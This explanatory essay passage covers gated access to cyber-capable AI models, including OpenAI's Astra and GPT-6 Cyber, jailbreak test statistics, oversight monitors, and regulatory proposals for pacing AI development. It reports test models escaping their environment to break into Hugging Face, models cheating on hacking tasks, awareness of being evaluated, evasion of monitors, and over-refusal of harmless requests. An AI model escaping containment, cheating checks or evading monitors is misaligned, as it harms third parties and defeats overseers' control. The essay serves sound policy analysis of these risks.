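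The August changes were partly a response to complaints. Many defenders were getting frequent refusals from leading AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Even the previous specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests. OpenAI also argued that defenders had little time to prepare before attackers used AI on a large scale. Both are reasons to want wider access, but the announcement contains no evidence that earlier members had used their access safely.

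Members must verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about their use. From September 1, individuals also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account harder to steal. Those who don't turn on the required account protection get only standard access to Astra, so a researcher can lose Blue without misusing anything. Members may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI does not let them build Daybreak access into products for their customers.

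### The Critical rating and the release

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its experts had asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised the attempts without giving advice. Up to 64 AI agents worked in parallel. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

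Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, is weaker evidence because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it used a different one it recalled.

Results from Irregular, an outside security lab, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because Irregular tested Astra without internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave it access to the web. But because the Critical threshold concerns well-protected systems, the rating depends heavily on OpenAI's own experiments. Their result is more credible because the company had some reason to avoid a rating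 that would delay its product.

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay Astra, whereas a government order had led Anthropic to suspend its models in June (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that a limited set of Daybreak organizations got Astra on September 3 and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it "in the coming days". By the end of the month, Astra also powered dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents.

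At launch, users could ask Astra to review code for security problems but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave the full cyber abilities to "alpha testers", including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organizations. It told Fortune (2026) that it would extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". OpenAI gave no figure for calibration comparable to the engine shutdown rate that aircraft manufacturers knew they had to meet to qualify for longer routes.

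### What the 91.5% refusal rate leaves out

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks (95% confidence interval 88.4 to 94.4%), compared with 59% for Sol (53.9 to 64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so chance does not explain the difference. But the design of the test favoured Astra. OpenAI designed the requests to defeat earlier models such as Sol, and produced them using AI models instructed to get past the refusals of its GPT models. Half came from an attacking model not used in Astra's training, which implies that Astra had trained against the source of the other half.

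The result also doesn't measure how often Astra refuses harmful requests in everyday use, because ordinary misuse is often less sophisticated than these prompts and the test left out the filters that protect the public version. A determined attacker, however, can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. This only illustrates how quickly a small failure rate can add up, since real attempts are not independent and the filters would stop some of them.

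A fixed list of prompts also misses attackers who split a job into harmless-looking steps across several conversations or accounts, a danger OpenAI acknowledges. In separate tests with attackers that adapted to Astra's answers, OpenAI found that Astra did better than earlier models. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that was serious by OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new ways to get help with exploits, then took steps to block them.

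In another OpenAI test, based partly on real conversations, Astra's average cyber safety score for ordinary chat was 0.970, slightly below Sol's 0.983. A score of 1 means that every response was safe. On the more realistic of two sets of agentic tasks, Astra scored 0.997, up from Sol's 0.985. A single refusal rate for deliberate jailbreaks does not show these differences.

The jailbreak test contained only requests that the model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested both harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also wrongly refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. OpenAI has not published a false positive rate for everyday programming and security work. It tested the filters on cyber requests, but used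 deliberately difficult cases, so the results don't measure how often the filters block ordinary users.

### Restricted accounts and paused tasks

OpenAI warned before the launch that Astra's safeguards would create "more friction than we ultimately intend". They might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Some restrictions apply to particular accounts. If an account's activity looks risky, such as repeated attempts to combine exploits, OpenAI may examine it more closely, usually automatically and sometimes by hand. It can then increase monitoring, switch the account to a version of Astra that refuses most dual-use cyber requests, tell the user to apply for Daybreak, or ban the account. Targeting accounts leaves most users unaffected, but a security researcher's normal work can look much like an attacker's. OpenAI calls account-level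 enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that it may flag valuable defensive work.

One account can also represent thousands of people if a company builds an app on OpenAI's model. The company can attach an identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can restrict one person instead of the whole app.

A separate monitor checks whether Astra itself goes beyond what the user asked, for example by deleting data or entering a system without permission. It reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, and can pause the task if it detects a serious problem. In some products, including ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, the user may then read an explanation and decide whether to continue. For developers who connect to Astra through their own software, the task may end with no way to resume it.

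This is a form of human escalation in which the customer decides. That makes sense when an agent has misunderstood the customer, who knows what the task was supposed to involve. It wouldn't stop a malicious customer, who would approve the action, so OpenAI uses separate filters for misuse. The monitor also runs while the agent works, so a harmful action may already have happened by the time it intervenes.

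### OpenAI's own use of its models

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved. Vetting customers could not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was running the models itself.

OpenAI later concluded from further tests that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the break-in. If so, it had been running the models in its own tests with weaker safeguards than those on its public products. Developers have some reason to do this, since they cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But such tests require a very secure environment, which access tiers for customers do not provide.

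The company then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, and some smaller experiments were still on hold on September 1. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new rules. Monitors must now cover all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model as capable as Sol or better can use tools, some of which earlier monitoring had left out. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

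The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their output. Safeguards therefore burden a company as well as its customers, in this case by requiring more computing power and delaying research.

OpenAI also built a test based on the break-in. It gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack, to see whether the models would cheat. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But Astra may sometimes behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. In simulated programming work at OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for Sol. OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model is reliable.

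Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded, partly because it has more control over what appears in its written reasoning. The monitors that pause customers' tasks and those that protect OpenAI's own research both depend partly on that written reasoning. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for complex tasks.

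### GPT-6 Cyber

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work and also rated Critical. Only selected Daybreak Red customers can use it at first, and OpenAI plans to offer it to the rest of that tier later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

OpenAI's tests suggest that the model could help defenders considerably. It developed working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, compared with 166 for Sol using the same research setup. It also found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the software's owners were told about all the flaws that OpenAI presented and patched them. The number of attacks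 this prevented is unknown, as it is for Anthropic's restricted model.

GPT-6 Cyber is closer in ability to Astra, the model already on general sale, than these figures suggest. On ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and Astra 42.4%. Restricting GPT-6 Cyber therefore achieves little unless Astra's safeguards also hold, because an attacker who got past them would have most of the same ability.

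O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that vetted access favours large companies, which can afford the necessary contracts, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies depend on may not get the same tools. OpenAI does accept applications from individuals, and its *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, which should help with the cost. But a maintainer still has to apply, pass the vetting and find time to fix whatever the model finds.

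Some members also worried about how OpenAI would use their work. In late October, the company told them it would begin using data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Security researchers complained that they might be training a competitor to their own businesses. Fouad Matin, who leads safety work at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Some monitoring of vetted users is necessary to detect stolen accounts and misuse, but researchers may stay away if they think the monitoring exposes their discoveries.

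OpenAI has not published how many applicants it rejects, how long approval takes, how often thieves take over members' accounts, or how many members misuse their access. It has also not reported how often Astra's monitor pauses legitimate tasks. Without these figures, outsiders can compare what the models do at each tier but cannot tell how much harm the tiers prevent or how many defenders they keep out.

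## How far lessons from medicine and product safety carry over to AI

When the US banned lawn darts in 1988, people still had the sets they had already bought. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have this problem, because customers send requests over the internet and never hold a copy. This is the best reason to expect restrictions to work better for AI than for most products. But AI models change faster than drugs or airliners, have far more uses, and attract people who look for ways around the rules.

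### Control over a hosted model

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named the idea behind today's vetting programmes. In an early example, OpenAI let approved users reach its language model GPT-3 through a website or their own software instead of publishing the model. OpenAI had released GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, in stages in 2019, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI.

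Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both a file and a tool. Anyone with the file can copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards, but someone who can only send requests can't. Releasing part of the file is a poor compromise. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they published the model without the code that produces its text. Users got the whole chatbot if they found a substitute for the code online, and no text if they didn't.

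Structured access therefore needs two sets of controls. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what, while controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering or copying the model to escape those limits. Shevlane compares the arrangement to laboratories that make DNA to order and screen each order in case the customer wants to build a weapon. These laboratories are a closer match than a pharmacy because they judge every order by its content.

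Hosting also allows a much quicker response. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as soon as the June export-control order took effect, whereas the FDA needed more than five years to bring in stricter rules for fentanyl. But a company that can tighten a restriction in hours can loosen it, or cut off legitimate users, just as fast. It also can't take back the answers its model has given, so anyone who had obtained a working exploit before the shutdown still had it afterwards.

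Hosting a model does not by itself prevent misuse. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. The group had built its own software around a commercially available model, so RUSI argues that tools and skilled operators matter as well as the model.

Shevlane's paper explains how a developer could control access but doesn't measure how much harm such controls prevent or how often users bypass them.

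### Fast-changing models with many uses

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A drug manufacturer's first REMS assessment is due within 18 months of the REMS being approved, and at its current pace Anthropic would release about seven versions in that time. New laws can take longer still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

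Some of the old evidence remains useful for a new version, however. A company can quickly run the same harmful and harmless requests through each version's safeguards. The FAA likewise relied on tests when it approved the new Boeing 777. But such tests cover only the dangers their designers thought of, and a new model may have abilities that the old tests leave out.

The range of uses is harder to deal with, because a drug's label lists a few conditions, while the same AI model can draft a letter, explain a virus and write an exploit. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as requiring a government licence for a product, based at least partly on experiments its maker must carry out. They found that AI fits this approach badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the odds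 of some harms, harm can spread from one person to another, and many parties build and run a system. They still thought that better testing methods and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these problems.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their paper, argues that approval regulation deserves serious consideration but lists seven recommendations as necessary groundwork. It also notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. Those approvals show that a regulator can assess AI, but a device that reads scans has a defined purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. Neither work tests whether an agency would judge a general-purpose model any better than its developer does.

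Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, suggests dividing up the model's knowledge instead of approving the whole model. One example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. An attacker can also break an obviously harmful question into several innocent-looking ones like this, and a classifier that sees only the text can't tell who is asking. The proposed system would work like this:

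1. Experts sort the knowledge in a field into risk categories. In biology, basic facts might be low risk, gene-editing protocols moderate and viral surface proteins high.
2. Each category has a matching credential. Basic facts need none, the moderate category needs an identity check (under $2 per user), and the high one needs a biosafety certificate.
3. A classifier assigns the model's answer to a category.
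4. If the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and names the one required. In borderline cases it may generate the answer but log it and review it first.

If a company asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users can only gain, and safety doesn't suffer as long as the vetting keeps attackers out. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. But that is an average over all users, so like Anthropic's 5% figure for fallbacks, it understates the burden on biologists, who would face the check constantly.

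Nobody had tested classifiers on these risk categories when Wybitul wrote. One of the paper's three designs, which stores sensitive knowledge in separate parts of the model, was entirely theoretical. Some dangerous knowledge may be hard to divide into narrow topics, because legitimate users need all of it. The system would also link people's names to their questions and could shut out researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates. Anthropic and OpenAI run access programmes that are a cruder version of the idea, with credentials that cover a whole field instead of narrow topics within it.

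### Rare disasters and determined attackers

Doctors can estimate how many clozapine patients lose their neutrophils because enough people have taken the drug. The worst result of misusing an AI model might be an attack with an engineered virus, but no company can wait for several such attacks to calculate how often they happen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction cuts the yearly chance of such a disaster from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of five years without one is 99.5% with the restriction and 95.1% without it. Five years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the restriction worked, even though it had removed nine-tenths of the risk.

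Aviation regulators estimated the risk of losing both engines from the rate of single-engine shutdowns. AI companies could similarly track stolen accounts, harmful requests that get an answer, and jailbreaks found per 1,000 hours of testing. But the aviation estimate works only because most engine failures are independent. If somebody publishes a jailbreak, thousands of people can use it the same day, so a low failure rate per attempt may understate the risk.

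Attackers also adapt to safeguards, whereas most patients on thalidomide had no wish to defeat the programme that protected them. The programme's good record is therefore a poor guide to AI. The controls on cold tablets are a better guide, because an attacker can spread the steps of a job over several accounts or several companies' models, much as "smurfs" divided up their purchases. One company may be able to link the accounts it hosts, but companies would have to share records to follow an attacker from one to another. Pharmacies shared records of cold tablet sales through linked systems, but smurfing continued, so AI credentials would also need to be much harder to borrow than a driving licence.

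### Downloadable models and what bought time is worth

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer can then no longer monitor use, cut off an abuser, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. They cite researchers who spent less than $200 on computing to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B. A safety test of the published version therefore reveals little about the altered versions others make from it.

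Downloadable models have benefits too, because people can run them privately, adapt them to neglected languages, study them independently and avoid depending on a few companies. In 2024 a US government agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary.

Restricting one company's model may only delay access to similar capabilities, because other models catch up. According to RUSI, some downloadable models are now close to the leading hosted ones on cybersecurity tests, although the hosted models are still better at the hardest exploitation work. Rival hosted models catch up too. For example, OpenAI released Astra about five months after Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off general sale. OpenAI had its own safeguards, but the next developer may not.

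The value of that time depends on what people do with it. Suppose a new model makes ten extra attacks a month possible, and defenders need nine months to fix enough flaws to cut that number to five. If the company releases the model to everyone at once, about 68 attacks happen in those nine months (an average of 7.5 a month). If only vetted defenders have it and they fix the flaws before a rival's model arrives, none of the 68 happens. If they do nothing until then, the 68 attacks still happen, but nine months later.

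Anthropic's recent delay gives some idea of what a company can do with extra time. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to security and monitoring. Those staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. The work still matters for access, because a thief who stole the weights could use the model without going through any vetting programme.

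Extra time is probably less useful in biology than in software, because a population's immunity can't be updated as quickly as code. The introduction to Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement* suggests using a slowdown to improve security around biology laboratories and to work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Wider screening of DNA orders would be another good use of the time, since it would still help after capable models had spread.

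### A three-tier proposal

Toh and Jain want access to become narrower as models become more capable, with three tiers based on purpose.

| Tier | Intended users | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Students, teachers, the public | Broad, and anonymous use is acceptable | Open |
| AI for Exploration | Researchers, developers, businesses | Registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises | Open or gated |
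| Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organizations | Logged and revocable | Never public |

An assessor would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would determine the tier, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into the first tier by calling it educational. The autonomy rating would run from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it is deployed. A rating of 3 or 4 would move a system towards the top tier even if its other abilities were modest.

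Read literally, the rule would close Fable and Astra to the public, because both are at the frontier. The tiers would block much harmless use that the companies' classifiers allow, but they would not depend on those classifiers, which attackers can sometimes get past.

Toh and Jain have not tried the scheme on real systems, and their illustrative curves relating capability to access use no measured values. They acknowledge that the scheme relies on evaluation methods that are still immature, concentrates powerful AI in fewer hands, and can't prevent leaks or restrain developers in countries that refuse to take part.

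They would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers. Companies do this for their own models now.

### Who decides

Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. A security firm with the strongest model can find flaws and build products that a competitor without it can't match, so choosing who gets access affects business as well as safety. Selective access also lets an AI company earn money from a model it considers too dangerous to sell openly. This doesn't mean the danger is a pretext, but outsiders have little way to tell whether safety or revenue decided a particular case.

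RUSI asks who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what the people they exclude can do about it. It reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access a company has given them. Shevlane had anticipated the worry about companies' power over access, and suggested that governments could regulate these decisions or companies could hand them to a third party.

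So far, government involvement has not made the criteria more public. An executive order in early June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for the US government to see certain models before any other outside partner, but the threshold that determined which models it covered was classified. Ten days later the government issued the export-control order against Anthropic. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, whose AI Act sets out in published articles when officials may demand information about a model or evaluate it.

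Companies may also find a voluntary request hard to refuse, because trusted status can help them win government contracts. RUSI argues that a developer negotiating alone has little leverage and that a shared standard for access would give it something to cite.

The June order also showed customers in allied countries that they could lose access to a model overnight. RUSI expects more countries to turn to downloadable models, including Chinese ones, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. If legitimate users leave a monitored model for one that nobody monitors, the restriction has made misuse harder to detect. Drug regulators rarely faced this problem because patients who were refused a drug such as natalizumab could not copy it themselves.

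### The case for loosening

Leading developers have written rules that allow them to loosen their own safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar clause, on the grounds that its own model would then add little to the danger. Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if it lowered its safeguards.

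The reasoning is sound within its limits. In the invented example at the start, the strict classifier stopped 15 more harmful requests than the loosened one and blocked 9,000 more legitimate ones, or 600 for each additional harmful request stopped. If the users behind nine in ten of those harmful requests switch to a rival's unprotected model, the strict classifier prevents only 1.5 of the 15 and blocks 6,000 legitimate requests for each one it prevents.

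But nobody knows whether nine in ten would switch. Substitutes undid much of the benefit of the limits on cold tablets, but this apparently didn't happen with the pesticide bans. A company that loses customers because of its safeguards also has an incentive to judge its rival's model "comparable". And if every careful developer only has to stay slightly more protective than the least careful one, a single reckless release could lower standards across the industry.

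In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei makes the related argument that a leading company can pull others towards better practices. He says he told new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic.

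But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are racing ahead, which is when this argument would let the company set it aside. Without the promise, outsiders also have no agreed point at which to hold the company accountable. Amodei concedes that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and therefore thinks spreading them is not worth speeding up the race.

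Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down without a binding promise. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was insufficient by January. He also said the company would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. All these decisions depend on Anthropic's own judgement, so they offer weaker protection than a rule that someone else can enforce.

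### Amodei's proposal for outside testing and a waiting period

Amodei's essay, published on November 30, 2026, proposes US legislation on the most capable models that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators working inside the companies with employee-like access. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

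The waiting period is a scope restriction on the developer itself. Customer vetting can't provide this protection, as the July break-in by OpenAI's own test models showed. Amodei wants to prevent a model from immediately speeding up work on its successor, which would then speed up work on the next one.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Amodei calls the wait a first small step and says the company may lengthen it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the wait absurdly short. Over the six further model generations Häggström assumes, it would add 84 days in total, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law.

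Outside testing would need more time and access than evaluators usually get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that evaluators often have days instead of weeks. For example, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper describes three levels of access. At the first, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers. At the second, they see some of the model's internal workings, and at the third, they see everything and can retrain the model. Deeper access helps evaluators find dangerous abilities that simple questioning misses, but raises the risk that they leak or misuse what they learn.

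Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes a related plan under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover doubts that the auditors' approval would mean much, because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and auditors under pressure might approve it anyway. A fixed 90-day waiting period partly avoids this objection because it applies whatever the auditors think, but it doesn't help them decide what to do when the 90 days are over.

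David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are meant to control. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, adding that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is a serious objection to compulsory assessments. If one cost $5 million, it would take 0.05% of yearly revenue from a company with revenue of $10 billion, but half from a start-up with revenue of $10 million.

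The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would put little burden on a start-up unless it was training a frontier model. A law could also exempt models below a set capability level. Exempting every small company would be riskier. Safety advocates point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. The REMS law's limits on burdensome and anticompetitive restrictions are a partial precedent.

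Critics who want more regulation share some of Sacks's suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's plan partly addresses this concern by giving the government the final say. He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

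By December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. The main result was a voluntary accord, signed at the White House on September 29, in which the leading companies agreed to police themselves.
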